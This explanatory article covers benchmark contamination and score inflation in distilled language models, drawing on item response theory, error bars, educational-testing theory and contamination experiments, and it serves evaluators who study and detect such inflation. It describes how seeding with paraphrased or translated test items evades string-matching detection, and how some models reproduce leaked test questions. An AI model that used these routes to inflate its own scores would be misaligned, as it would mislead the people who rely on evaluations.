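# Telling real capability gains from benchmark-seeded score inflation in distilled models

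## Benchmarks, distillation and how test scores are modelled

Developers often train a smaller language model, the student, on the output of a stronger one, the teacher, a technique called distillation. Suppose a student gains ten points on a test after such training, and some of its training data came from that test's questions. The gain may come from improved skill, from learning patterns that help only on this test, or from having seen the questions in training, and the score alone can't distinguish these. Score inflation is the part of a gain that does not reflect the skill the test is meant to measure. Examination boards have long dealt with candidates who saw the paper in advance, and some of their methods also apply to language models.

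### Benchmarks and splits

A benchmark is a published set of questions or tasks, called items, with an answer key and a scoring rule. The usual score is the percentage of items a model gets right. GPQA, a common choice in distillation research, has 448 four-choice questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be hard to answer by searching the web. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled non-specialists with open web access and over half an hour per question scored 34 per cent, while people with or studying for a doctorate in the field scored 65 per cent. A harder subset, GPQA Diamond, keeps the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-specialists got wrong. It is now too easy for the strongest models, and *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of the model-comparison company Artificial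 Analysis, lists it as a legacy evaluation. Small student models still score close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so their scores have plenty of room to rise.

Hardly anyone cares about those 198 questions for their own sake. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, notes that a score describes performance on particular items, while the people who deploy or rank models read it as a measure of a hidden property such as reasoning or coding ability. That reading can be inflated, because training can raise the score on the items without changing the property.

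Benchmark makers usually divide their items into a training split to learn from, a development split for tuning choices, and a test split for the final score. ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, has about 1,100 training items, 500 development items and 672 test items in the version used in *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026). A student model that learns from the training split and improves on the test split has at least answered questions it had not seen in training. GPQA lacks this safeguard because its only split is the evaluation set, which is labelled "train" by default on the hosting site Hugging Face. Because of that label, paraphrased and translated GPQA questions ended up in the training data of the German-English model Soofi S, as its developers disclosed in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German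 and English* (2026).

### Two forms of distillation

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. Logit distillation trains the student model to match the teacher's probabilities.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, explained why the whole distribution is worth copying. A classifier gives a photograph of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but a far larger one than of being a carrot, and such ratios show how the teacher generalises. To make the small probabilities count, they divided each logit z by a temperature T before converting it:

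q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. For language models, Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, write the loss at one point in a text as

loss = −Σ_a q(a) log π(a)

where q(a) is the teacher's probability for token a, given the text so far, and π(a) is the student's. The loss is smallest when the two distributions coincide.

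An experiment by Hinton and colleagues is relevant to finding leaks in training data. They removed every handwritten 3 from the data used to distil a large network into a small one. After they adjusted one bias term to suit the test set, the small network still recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test. The large network's probabilities for images of other digits had evidently conveyed a good deal about what a 3 looks like.

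Sequence distillation trains the student only on text. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, developed it for machine translation. They trained a teacher, had it translate every sentence in the training set, then trained the student on those translations as if people had written them. They kept one translation per sentence, the best found in a search through several candidates. In the German experiments, that translation held on average 1.3 per cent of the teacher's probability, so the student saw only a small part of the teacher's distribution. Even so, their best student ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss in quality. In a later variant, on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher provides guidance throughout.

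Because sequence distillation needs no access to probabilities, anyone who can collect a model's answers can do it. It also doesn't seem to lower scores much. Liu and colleagues trained a student with 8 billion parameters on 939,000 instruction examples. It scored 30.2 per cent on GPQA when trained to match the teacher's probabilities, 30.6 per cent with sequence distillation, and 30.0 per cent with ordinary training on the same examples and no teacher. For an evaluator, the bigger difference is that sequence distillation leaves text that can be searched for test questions, whereas logit distillation conveys part of what the student learns through probabilities, which a text search can't check.

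### How benchmark items reach the student

Seeding means building training data from benchmark items. The following item from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic, illustrates the forms seeding can take. A woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. How much does she earn a day? The answer is $18.

| Form of seeding | What the student trains on |
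|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | The question word for word, usually with its answer |
| Paraphrase | The same ducks and the same numbers in other words |
| Translation | The question in Chinese or German; for a programming task, the solution in C instead of Python |
| Imitation | A new question on the old plan: a baker makes 40 rolls, keeps 15 and sells the rest at $3 each |
| Teacher-written solution | The teacher's working: 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs, and 9 × 2 = 18 dollars |
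| Teacher that trained on the item | Any output of that teacher, possibly with no ducks or eggs in it |

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, used this item to show how easily a paraphrase evades a search for shared strings of words. They had a strong model reword each test question, and reword it again if the search still detected it. The form of seeding affects the size of the gain. A small Llama 2 model that scored 14.6 per cent on GSM8K reached 100 after training on the test items themselves and 86.7 after training on paraphrases. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, a CodeLlama model rose from 32.9 per cent to 67.7 with reworded Python solutions, but only to 45.7 with solutions in C. The ordering of these results is more instructive than the numbers, because the models are old and the training was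 heavy (16 passes over the data in the Llama experiments on another benchmark, MMLU).

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) uses the term "semantic duplicates" for training examples that match a test item in meaning but differ in wording. Paraphrases and translations are usually semantic duplicates, and learning to solve a duplicate is enough to solve the test item. Imitations are harder to classify. A student that can work out the baker's takings can probably solve the ducks problem too, but a chemistry question modelled on a GPQA item may depend on a different fact, in which case learning to answer one helps little with the other.

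This can happen without anyone intending it. A teacher model that has learned a public benchmark can reproduce parts of it when asked for new exercises. Yang and colleagues found reworded versions of 12.8 per cent of HumanEval's problems in CodeAlpaca, a training set that GPT-3.5 had generated.

The last row of the table is the most awkward because the student's own data may contain nothing that resembles the test. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) created this case deliberately in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* by training teachers on GPQA questions and then training students on those teachers' number sequences, or on their answers to unrelated prompts. They also make a distinction that applies to every form of seeding. A student's gain counts as contamination if the teacher learned from evaluation items, and as transfer of task knowledge if the teacher learned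 only from a training split.

### Item response theory

A percentage score treats every item alike. Item response theory, the statistical framework behind many large-scale examinations, models each answer separately. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer depends on the gap between the test taker's ability θ and the item's difficulty b. Newsom (2025), in lecture slides on psychological measurement, gives it in this form:

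P(correct) = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

When ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half. The two-parameter model adds the item's discrimination a, which sets how sharply the item separates stronger from weaker test takers:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

With a = 1, this is the Rasch model. Suppose an item has difficulty 1 and a student has ability 0. If the item's discrimination is 1, the student's chance of answering correctly is 1 / (1 + e), or 27 per cent. If training raises the student's ability to 1, the chance rises to 50 per cent. On an item with the same difficulty but discrimination 2, the chance rises from 12 per cent to 50. The same gain in ability raises the chance by 23 points on one item and 38 on the other, so the gain in ability behind a ten-point rise on a benchmark depends on which items the benchmark contains.

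Multiple-choice tests need a further term, because a student that knows nothing still gets some answers right. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use a four-parameter version with a floor c for guessing and a ceiling d for items that even strong models miss:

P(correct) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

For a four-option question with a floor of 0.25 and a ceiling of 1, the 27 per cent above becomes 45 per cent. A low ceiling often means that the answer key is wrong. Land and Bikel built a detector on this idea. Of the 200 items it ranked as most suspicious, 95 per cent were mislabelled, judged by a strong model's labels.

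The difficulty of benchmark items is estimated from the answers of many models. Land and Bikel used 114 models and about 21,000 items, including items from GPQA Diamond. They chose the models so that no two had nearly the same pattern of right and wrong answers, which was sensible because so many models are distilled from the same teachers. The scale is relative, since adding a constant to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, so they fixed the average ability at about 0 and the standard deviation at about 1.

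People's opinions of difficulty are a poor substitute. NIST, the US standards agency, fitted a related statistical model to the answers of 22 language models on GPQA Diamond in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026). It found only a weak relationship between the question writers' difficulty labels and how difficult the questions were for the models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion*, the last chapter of the same textbook, reports that both the Rasch and the two-parameter models fit AI benchmark data well.

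An evaluator can use this to compare a student's answers with the results expected for its ability. Under the Rasch model, a student of ability 0 has a 12 per cent chance of answering an item of difficulty 2 correctly. If it repeatedly answers such items correctly while failing easier ones, one possible explanation is prior exposure to the items. The comparison works only if the difficulties are estimated from reference models, which the evaluator believes have not been exposed to the items. If most of the models used for the estimate have also trained on an item, it will appear easier than it is and the student's success will look ordinary.

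### How far a score moves by chance

Even an honest score is an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items of a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible items. If a model answers a share p of n items correctly, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The four students in Mansurov and colleagues' study averaged about 26 per cent on GPQA Diamond before distillation. For a single model scoring 26 per cent on the test's 198 questions, the standard error is √(0.26 × 0.74 / 198), or 3.1 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval (1.96 standard errors either way) is about 20 to 32 per cent, which includes the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A score of 26 per cent is therefore no evidence that the student knows any graduate-level science.

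Suppose the student gains ten points and reaches 36 per cent, where the standard error is 3.4. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(3.1² + 3.4²) = 4.6 points, and the interval for the gain would run from 1 to 19. But both scores come from the same questions, and Miller recommends comparing them question by question. If the two sets of answers correlate at 0.5, the standard error falls to 3.3 and the interval narrows to roughly 4 to 16. A ten-point gain on this benchmark is therefore unlikely to be luck, though a gain of three points, or six questions out of 198, could easily be.

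Scores become less precise when an evaluator divides the test. With 99 questions that the student has met and 99 that it has not, each half has a standard error of 4.4 points at 26 per cent correct. Reducing that to 1 point would take about 1,900 questions in each half, and translations of existing questions are not a substitute for new ones. In Miller's analysis of MGSM, which puts the same 250 mathematics problems into several languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points once the calculation allowed for the relationship between items. Asking each question several times helps a little by averaging out a model's run-to-run variation, but it adds no new questions.

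Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that error bars of this kind are usually too small on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. The effect is slight for a single score of 26 per cent on 198 items, where the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for small samples, runs from 20.4 to 32.5 per cent. The problem is more serious for small subsets and for scores near 0 or 100 per cent.

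NIST distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Miller's standard error formula suits the second, which is more relevant to skill, and overstates the uncertainty about the first. But the formula also assumes that the test questions are typical of the wider set, which is no longer true for a student model that has trained on them. If a benchmark had 10,000 leaked questions, that student's standard error would be at most half a percentage point, even though its score could be off by 50 points.

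## Three kinds of score gain, and which count as capability

To detect a bias of that kind, an evaluator has to compare the student's improvement on different sets of questions.

### Splitting a gain into parts

The sets are the exposed items, whose content has reached the student in training; the secure items of the same benchmark, whose content has not; and the items of other tests of the same skill. Let G_exposed, G_secure and G_other be the student's gains on them. A gain here is the student's score minus the score of an otherwise identical student that trained without the seeded examples. Then

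item-specific gain = G_exposed − G_secure

benchmark-specific gain = G_secure − G_other

general gain = G_other

If a share w of the benchmark's items is exposed, the total gain on the benchmark is

G = w(G_exposed − G_secure) + (G_secure − G_other) + G_other

Suppose seeding raises a student's score by 18 points on the exposed half of a benchmark, by 10 on the secure half and by 4 on another test of the same skill. The benchmark score rises by 14 points. Of these, 4 are item-specific ((18 − 10) / 2, because only half the items are exposed), 6 are benchmark-specific (10 − 4) and 4 are general. If the developer reports all 14 as a gain in the skill, 10 of them are score inflation.

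The formula holds whatever the numbers are, but the item-specific part is meaningful only if the exposed and secure items are equally hard and cover the same material. An experimenter can arrange this by choosing at random which items to seed. Someone who receives a finished model can't, and must first find out which items it was exposed to. The benchmark-specific part requires a second test on which the student scores well above guessing. It also requires a common scale, since ten points on an easy test and ten on a hard one may reflect different gains in ability. In raw points, this part can even be negative. In a programming experiment in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, scores rose more on the other test than on the benchmark's own secure items. Converting scores to ability estimates would help, but only if a set of reference models has been run on both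 tests.

The estimates are also noisy. With 99 items in each half and scores near 26 per cent, the item-specific difference has a standard error of about 6 points, even if the evaluator compares answers question by question and those answers correlate at 0.5.

### Four hard cases

These definitions sort gains by where they appear, regardless of the training text's form or the developer's intent. For example, if a student trains on a German translation of a GPQA question and is then tested on the English original, the item is exposed, because a translation is a semantic duplicate. If the student improves on this question but not on comparable secure ones, the gain is item-specific. Carrying an answer from one language to another is a real ability, but it isn't the scientific ability GPQA is meant to measure.

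A training problem that is more general than the test item is harder to classify. Suppose the item asks for a program that sorts three numbers, and the training data include a problem about sorting a list of any length. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* counts the general problem as a semantic duplicate, since anyone who can solve it can solve the item, and notes that other definitions leave such problems out. The item is therefore exposed, but that doesn't settle what kind of gain followed. A student that can sort any list has learned something useful well beyond this benchmark, and its gain should also appear on secure items and other tests that involve sorting. Pushed far enough, this definition of a duplicate would make every good textbook a source of contamination, since a chapter on sorting contains the solution to all the exercises on sorting.

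Training on a benchmark's official training split exposes no test items unless the splits overlap, so it should produce no item-specific gain. Any other gain may be benchmark-specific or general, and a different test is needed to distinguish them. The same people usually wrote both splits to the same plan, so a student model can learn their habits from the training split and use them on the test split. Training on the training split is legitimate, and it was the normal way to use a benchmark before large language models, when every competitor trained on the same split. Comparisons become unfair when some models have trained on it and others haven't.

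The last case is a student that learns from the teacher's worked answer to a test item. The worked answer to the ducks problem in GSM8K gives the result, $18, and also shows a method, which is to subtract what is used and multiply the remainder by the price. A student might remember the number, learn the method, or both. Its item-specific gain is only how much more it improves on the ducks problem than on secure problems that need the same method. If no secure item needs the method, a student that has learned it can't be told apart from one that has memorised the answer. That could happen often on a benchmark like GPQA, where a question may depend on a fact that no other question uses.

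### Koretz's account of inflated scores

Educational testing has a well-developed account, mostly due to the Harvard education researcher Daniel Koretz, of how a score can rise more than the skill it measures. The account starts from the fact that a test covers only a sample of a skill. In *Measuring Up*, Koretz (2008) imagines a magazine that chooses student interns partly by their vocabulary. A typical adolescent knows far too many words to test, so the editor picks a few. Those words are useful only because applicants who know more of them tend to know more of the others. An applicant who learned the list in advance would get full marks, and the editor would learn nothing about the rest of that applicant's vocabulary. In an interview with Education Week (2008), Koretz compared a test to a political poll, in which a small sample stands for a large population.

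Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001), in *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*, turned this into a framework for separating meaningful gains from inflated ones. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, give a fuller version. They treat a test as a collection of "performance elements", a deliberately vague term for anything that affects the score or the conclusion people draw from it. An element's test weight is the sensitivity of the score to performance on that element:

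λ_i = ∂ζ / ∂π_i

where ζ is the score and π_i is performance on element i. Its inference weight is its importance to the conclusion, which people can rarely state exactly. Some elements matter to the conclusion and appear on the test. Many more matter and never appear. Others, such as the layout of the questions, affect the score but have no bearing on the conclusion.

When little depends on the scores, a mismatch between the two kinds of weight does limited harm, because pupils who are good at the tested elements are mostly good at the untested ones too. Pressure to raise scores can break that link. Suppose a subject has ten equally important topics, and the test covers four of them equally. If teaching raises mastery of those four by 20 points and doesn't change the other six, the score rises by 20 points but mastery of the subject rises by only 8.

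Koretz and his co-authors call this shift of effort towards tested material "reallocation". They use "coaching" to mean teaching that focuses on details of the test that don't matter to the conclusion drawn from the scores. Koretz and Béguin cite a preparation book for a Massachusetts school examination. Questions on the Pythagorean theorem usually have whole-number answers, so the book told pupils to use the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13 and their multiples. A pupil could get such a question right without knowing the theorem, so this kind of coaching makes scores misleading even about the tested topic. Reallocation does make pupils better at the tested topics, but it is a mistake to let those topics represent the whole subject. Matching the test closely to the curriculum is therefore not enough to prevent inflation, as Koretz argued in *Alignment, high stakes, and the inflation of test scores*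 (2005).

Phelps (2017), however, in *The “Teaching to the Test” Family of Fallacies*, rejects the idea that high stakes inflate scores by encouraging teaching to the test, and blames lax test security. The same disagreement applies to machine learning benchmarks. If leaks cause nearly all inflation, keeping the items secret will solve the problem. But a student model's score can be inflated even if no benchmark items have leaked, if Koretz is right.

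The table sets the school practices beside their counterparts in distillation.

| In a school | In a distilled student | Where the gain is likely to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons drop untested topics (reallocation) | The training data concentrate on the benchmark's topics | At topics the benchmark leaves out |
| Lessons drill a small detail that recurs on the test (coaching on content) | Imitated questions keep returning to one fact or trick | At tests that use other details |
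| Pupils learn to exploit the style of the questions (coaching on form) | The student learns the four-option layout and the expected form of answer | At tests in another format |
| Pupils see the paper in advance | The student trains on copies, paraphrases or translations | Often at the exposed items |

The parallel is imperfect. Koretz's theory concerns people under pressure, whereas seeding can happen by accident. School hours are also limited, so spending more time on tested topics usually means spending less on something else. A developer can often add benchmark-like data without removing anything, so untested skills may stay the same. As the ten-topic example shows, a score can be inflated even when untested skills don't decline.

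Unlike most pupils, a language model that has only been pretrained may know the answer to a multiple-choice question but fail to give it in the required format. Some training on format therefore corrects a score that was too low. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) found that models scored poorly at first on a test of clinical decision-making, but about as well as doctors once they were familiar with the task.

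The school research also suggests caution about old evidence for a benchmark. The handbook *Educational Measurement* (2026) builds on work by Koretz and Hamilton showing that evidence gathered under low stakes can't justify using a test for accountability. Similarly, a benchmark may track a skill well when it is new but stop doing so once developers train towards it.

### Does only general gain count?

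The case for counting only general gain as capability has four premises:

1. To credit a model with a capability is to predict how it will perform across a domain of tasks, nearly all of them absent from the benchmark.
2. A higher score supports that prediction only if the improvement extends to the absent tasks.
3. Item-specific gain stops at the exposed items, and benchmark-specific gain stops at the benchmark.
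4. Other tests of the same skill are a fair sample of the absent tasks.

If all four premises hold, only general gain is evidence of greater capability. Premise 3 is true by definition. Premise 4 is the most likely to fail in practice, because the second test may be too hard for the student or may measure something else. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* uses grade-school science questions as the second test for a benchmark of logic puzzles, and acknowledges that a flat score on such imperfect tests is only weak evidence that nothing transferred.

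A deeper objection concerns premise 1, and the same paper traces this objection to the AI researcher François Chollet, among others. Developers can train a model on every common task, so that users rarely ask for anything unfamiliar, instead of aiming for an ability that carries over to unfamiliar tasks. If a model fixes code and drafts contracts well, its customers have little reason to care how it would do on tasks nobody gives it. On this view, a gain can be worth having even if it doesn't carry over to other tasks, and the practical usefulness of language models suggests that the approach works.

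The paper calls the objection valid but gives two replies. First, the standard theory of machine learning assumes a strict separation between training and test data, so developers who abandon that separation should say so. Second, even a model that handles everything between its training examples perfectly may not cope with tasks outside their range.

So a developer who takes this approach can claim only that the student has improved at four-option graduate science questions of the GPQA type, not that its scientific reasoning has improved. Benchmark-specific gain then counts as capability, because the claim is about new questions of that type. Item-specific gain still doesn't count, since nobody needs a model to answer questions whose answers are already published. Both sides therefore need secure items. They disagree about whether a second test is also necessary, which depends on how broad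 a claim the developer wants to make.

### Training on the test task

Much of the training aimed at benchmarks doesn't use the benchmark items themselves. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about evaluation tasks during training. Examples include putting question-and-answer templates into pretraining data and choosing pretraining data by its effect on benchmark scores. They don't regard this as malpractice, but they think it makes comparisons between models misleading.

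The researchers tested 56 base models (models that have not been tuned to follow instructions), with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They split the models into older and newer groups at November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention such practices around then. With equal pretraining compute, the newer models scored on average 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a mathematics test. The researchers then gave every model the same further training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples before GSM8K. After this training, they found no significant difference between the two groups. They could also create the gap by giving the extra training to copies of the older models, and remove it by training both the copies and the originals.

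Changing the question format helped identify the cause. On ARC-Challenge and the commonsense test HellaSwag, evaluators usually score each possible answer by how likely the model rates it as a continuation of the question. The newer models had no advantage in that format. When the researchers listed all the options and asked for a choice, as MMLU does, the newer models did much better than the older ones. Scoring MMLU by likelihood instead removed their lead. A gain from memorised answers would be unlikely to depend so heavily on format, so the newer models were probably just better at multiple-choice questions.

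This result also shows a weakness in the definition of general gain. A student that has only become better at handling the multiple-choice format will improve on all three of MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. An evaluator who uses one of them to check another will wrongly record a general gain in knowledge or reasoning. The second test should therefore differ from the benchmark in both format and questions.

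Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model the same task-specific training before comparing them. They liken this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, and the organisers let everyone train at altitude instead of banning it. Giving models the same training moved them an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and moved one model 21 places.

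The adjusted scores are harder to interpret. Training on 600,000 mathematics examples may well teach both mathematics and GSM8K's style. If so, the older models caught up partly in skill, and the newer models' lead was real but easy to acquire. The remedy also doesn't correct for leaked items, because shared practice questions don't give the other models the answers that one student has memorised.

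Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the approach to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, training every model separately for each benchmark. They measured how well the benchmarks agreed on the order of the models with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Average agreement rose from 0.52 to 0.76, with increases for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Even between the two mathematics tests, agreement was only 0.55 before the extra training and 0.84 afterwards. Without that training, one test of a skill is a fairly poor guide to another, so a single test represents a whole subject less well for language models than for school students.

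Zhang and colleagues describe the adjusted score as a measure of a model's potential rather than its performance as released. That is useful for choosing a model to adapt, but a company deploying a distilled student as is also needs the unadjusted score. The method can also be hard to apply, because many benchmarks no longer come with training data and some companies don't make it easy to fine-tune their models.

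Wang and Heckel remove the need for a training set. Their method first trains a model on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the expected form. It then trains the model on the benchmark's own questions without using their answer key, rewarding answers that match the majority of the model's own attempts. They avoided ordinary fine-tuning partly because results on the mathematics benchmark MATH500 varied by over 16 points depending on which dataset supplied the 1,000 training examples.

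Wang and Heckel applied this method to a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and to several versions that other teams had trained further to reason. Their reported scores averaged 27 points above the original's, but almost the whole gap disappeared. One version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, did keep a consistent lead. It is a student trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. Wang and Heckel conclude that distillation from a strong teacher can improve reasoning beyond what familiarity with the task provides. The result is encouraging, but a student that had memorised some of the items would also keep its lead, so the conclusion needs support from secure items.

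*Leaderboard Incentives*, a 2026 conference paper, also gives a theoretical argument for the remedy. It treats developers as players in a game who choose how much to train towards a benchmark. Under current practice the game has no Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own. If evaluators tune every model before testing, then under mild conditions there is exactly one equilibrium, and in it the models are ranked by their underlying quality.

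### Benchmaxxing and leaked items

By 2026, "benchmaxxing" was the common word for heavy optimisation towards a benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses the word only when the test examples stay out of training. The developer might generate similar questions, tune the model to the answer format or guess what the grader rewards. The paper uses "benchleaking" for cases where the test examples enter training and the score therefore reflects recall.

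Benchmaxxing and benchleaking call for different evidence. A benchmaxxed model scores well on the original questions and worse on altered or newly written ones. On 89 programming tasks, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in 83.8 per cent of attempts at the original versions but only 68.0 per cent after small changes to the requirements or starting code. For benchleaking, the researchers looked for models that write out complete test questions and answers that were not in their input. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a base model from Baidu, did this for 96.3 per cent of HumanEval and 34.6 per cent of GPQA's main set. A student built on such a model has already been exposed to test items, even if the distillation data are clean.

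A drop on altered tasks could also come from leaked items, or from alterations that made the tasks harder. Verbatim reproduction is strong evidence of a leak, but its absence doesn't rule one out, because a student that learned from paraphrases may never produce the original wording. Paraphrases don't fit neatly under either term, because they express the same content in new text.

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) uses the similar-sounding term "benchmark-specific training" to mean deliberately including a benchmark's datasets in training, which can produce item-specific gain as easily as benchmark-specific gain. All these terms describe what went into the training, whereas the three kinds of gain describe the result. Benchmaxxing should mainly produce benchmark-specific gain and leaks mainly item-specific gain, but experiments with rewritten questions show that training on some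 of a benchmark's items can also raise scores on the rest.

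## What happens when a student is trained on rewritten test questions

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues ran the most detailed of these experiments in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They trained a student on duplicates of half a benchmark, then tested it on both halves and on a second benchmark that measures a similar skill. Comparing the scores separates the three kinds of gain.

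### Training on half a benchmark

The student was Olmo 3 Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model that answers without reasoning at length first. Its developers released all of its training data (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*), so outsiders can check which test questions the data contains. The teacher, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote a worked answer to every training question. The researchers then trained Olmo on the questions and worked answers with LoRA, which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

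They used three benchmarks, each with a partner:

- MuSR's murder mysteries are 250 stories of about 900 words, with two suspects each. The partner is TrueDetective, a set of detective puzzles by human authors.
- MBPP is a set of 427 short Python exercises. The partner is HumanEval.
- ZebraLogic has 1,000 grid puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house, what they drink and so on. The partner is ARC-Challenge, the grade-school science test.

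Some students trained on exact copies of the questions, and others trained on semantic duplicates. For MuSR, the researchers kept the facts behind a mystery and had GPT-4 write a new story around them, sometimes after changing facts that don't affect the solution. For MBPP, they used five rewordings of each exercise and five different programs that solve it. For ZebraLogic, they reworded the puzzle, shuffled its clues or changed its theme, for example from colours to shapes.

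The table gives the main results in per cent correct. Each benchmark has one starting score, which serves for both halves.

| Benchmark and training data | Exposed half | Secure half | Partner test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR: no extra training | 66.0 | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR: exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR: same facts, new story | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| MuSR: all facts about the innocent suspect changed | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
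| MBPP: no extra training | 46.4 | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP: exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP: semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| ZebraLogic: no extra training | 36.9 | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic: exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic: reworded | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| ZebraLogic: shuffled, re-themed and reworded | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |

The standard errors are about 3 points for each half of MuSR and MBPP, 2 for each half of ZebraLogic, and between 1.5 and 4 for the partner tests.

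### MuSR: one rule solves every mystery

On MuSR, the student gained about 21 points whether or not the question had appeared in its training data, so the item-specific gain was close to zero. Training on rewritten stories worked as well as training on exact copies.

The benchmark's design suggests why. *MuSR* (Sprague, Ye and colleagues, 2023) generated every mystery from the same rule. The murderer has a means, a motive and an opportunity, while the innocent suspect has two of the three and a suspicious fact irrelevant to the crime. GPT-4 scored 65.6 per cent when asked to think step by step, 80.4 when the prompt also explained how to solve such mysteries, and 86.0 when it included a solved example too. That gain of 20.4 points is almost exactly Olmo's, and it took no training. Olmo probably learned from 125 worked answers to check each suspect for means, motive and opportunity. This habit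 helps on any MuSR mystery, much as the 3:4:5 ratio helped pupils in Massachusetts on one examination.

The quality of the worked answers also mattered. In a shorter version of the experiment, students trained on exact copies reached 87.1 per cent with answers from Opus 4.5 and 82.5 per cent with answers from GPT-4.1 mini. The teachers scored 91.6 and 84.0 per cent on MuSR, so each student scored a little below its teacher.

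Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that duplication causes the gains, and that similarity of topic isn't enough. Their evidence is that Olmo's score stayed between 65 and 69 per cent when they trained it on the texts in its own training data that most resembled MuSR items without duplicating them. But those data contained nothing much like a MuSR mystery, so the comparison can't show what ordinary practice on such mysteries would do. The secure half is more informative, because its stories had no duplicates in the training set and the student improved on them just as much. For those stories, the training examples were only other mysteries built on the same plan. A developer could probably have got the same gain from 125 newly generated mysteries, without exposing any test items.

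### Whether the MuSR gain went any further

The researchers call benchmark-specific gain "shallow generalization" and apply the term to the MuSR result. This reading depends on the flat TrueDetective score, and they acknowledge that Olmo scores near chance on that test.

*True Detective* (Del and Fishel, 2022) contains 191 puzzles of about 1,200 words each, taken from a website where amateurs and professionals publish short mysteries. Most have four or five possible answers, so guessing gives about 24 per cent. People solve 47 per cent on average. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent when it answered at once and 38 per cent when it reasoned first. Even with the puzzle author's own explanation in the prompt, the better of two GPT-3.5 models scored only 63 per cent. A test this hard may not detect a real but modest improvement in a 7-billion-parameter student.

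The item response model gives a rough idea of how much transfer TrueDetective could fail to detect. Assuming a guessing floor of 50 per cent for MuSR and 24 per cent for TrueDetective, and a discrimination of 1 for all items on both tests, the rise on MuSR is a gain of about 1.8 in ability. If all of that gain carried over, a student whose true starting score on TrueDetective was 28 per cent would reach about 45, which would be easy to notice, but one who started at 25 per cent would reach only about 30. Olmo's measured score of 28.3 has a standard error of 3.3, so it is compatible with either starting score. The flat result makes full transfer unlikely but doesn't exclude it, and partial transfer could easily have gone unnoticed.

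Scores on five other tests of science, reading and common sense changed by at most 1.4 points after the MuSR training. This is good evidence that the training did no general harm, but weaker evidence about transfer, since none of these tests involves weighing evidence in a long story.

### MBPP: copies and rewritten versions do different things

Trained on exact copies of MBPP exercises, the student improved by 16.6 points on the exposed half but only 2.4 on the secure half, so the gain is mostly item-specific. Each exercise requires a different small program, and no single rule solves them all, so memorising one solution helps little with the others.

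Training on semantic duplicates raised the score on the exposed half by 8.7 points and on the secure half by 7.2. Each exercise had several wordings and several programs, so the student got more varied practice and could not do well by memorising one text. The rise on the secure half is uncertain, because it is only about one and a half standard errors if the scores before and after are treated as independent. The "secure" exercises also weren't fully secure, because the researchers had found natural duplicates of every MBPP test item in Olmo's training data.

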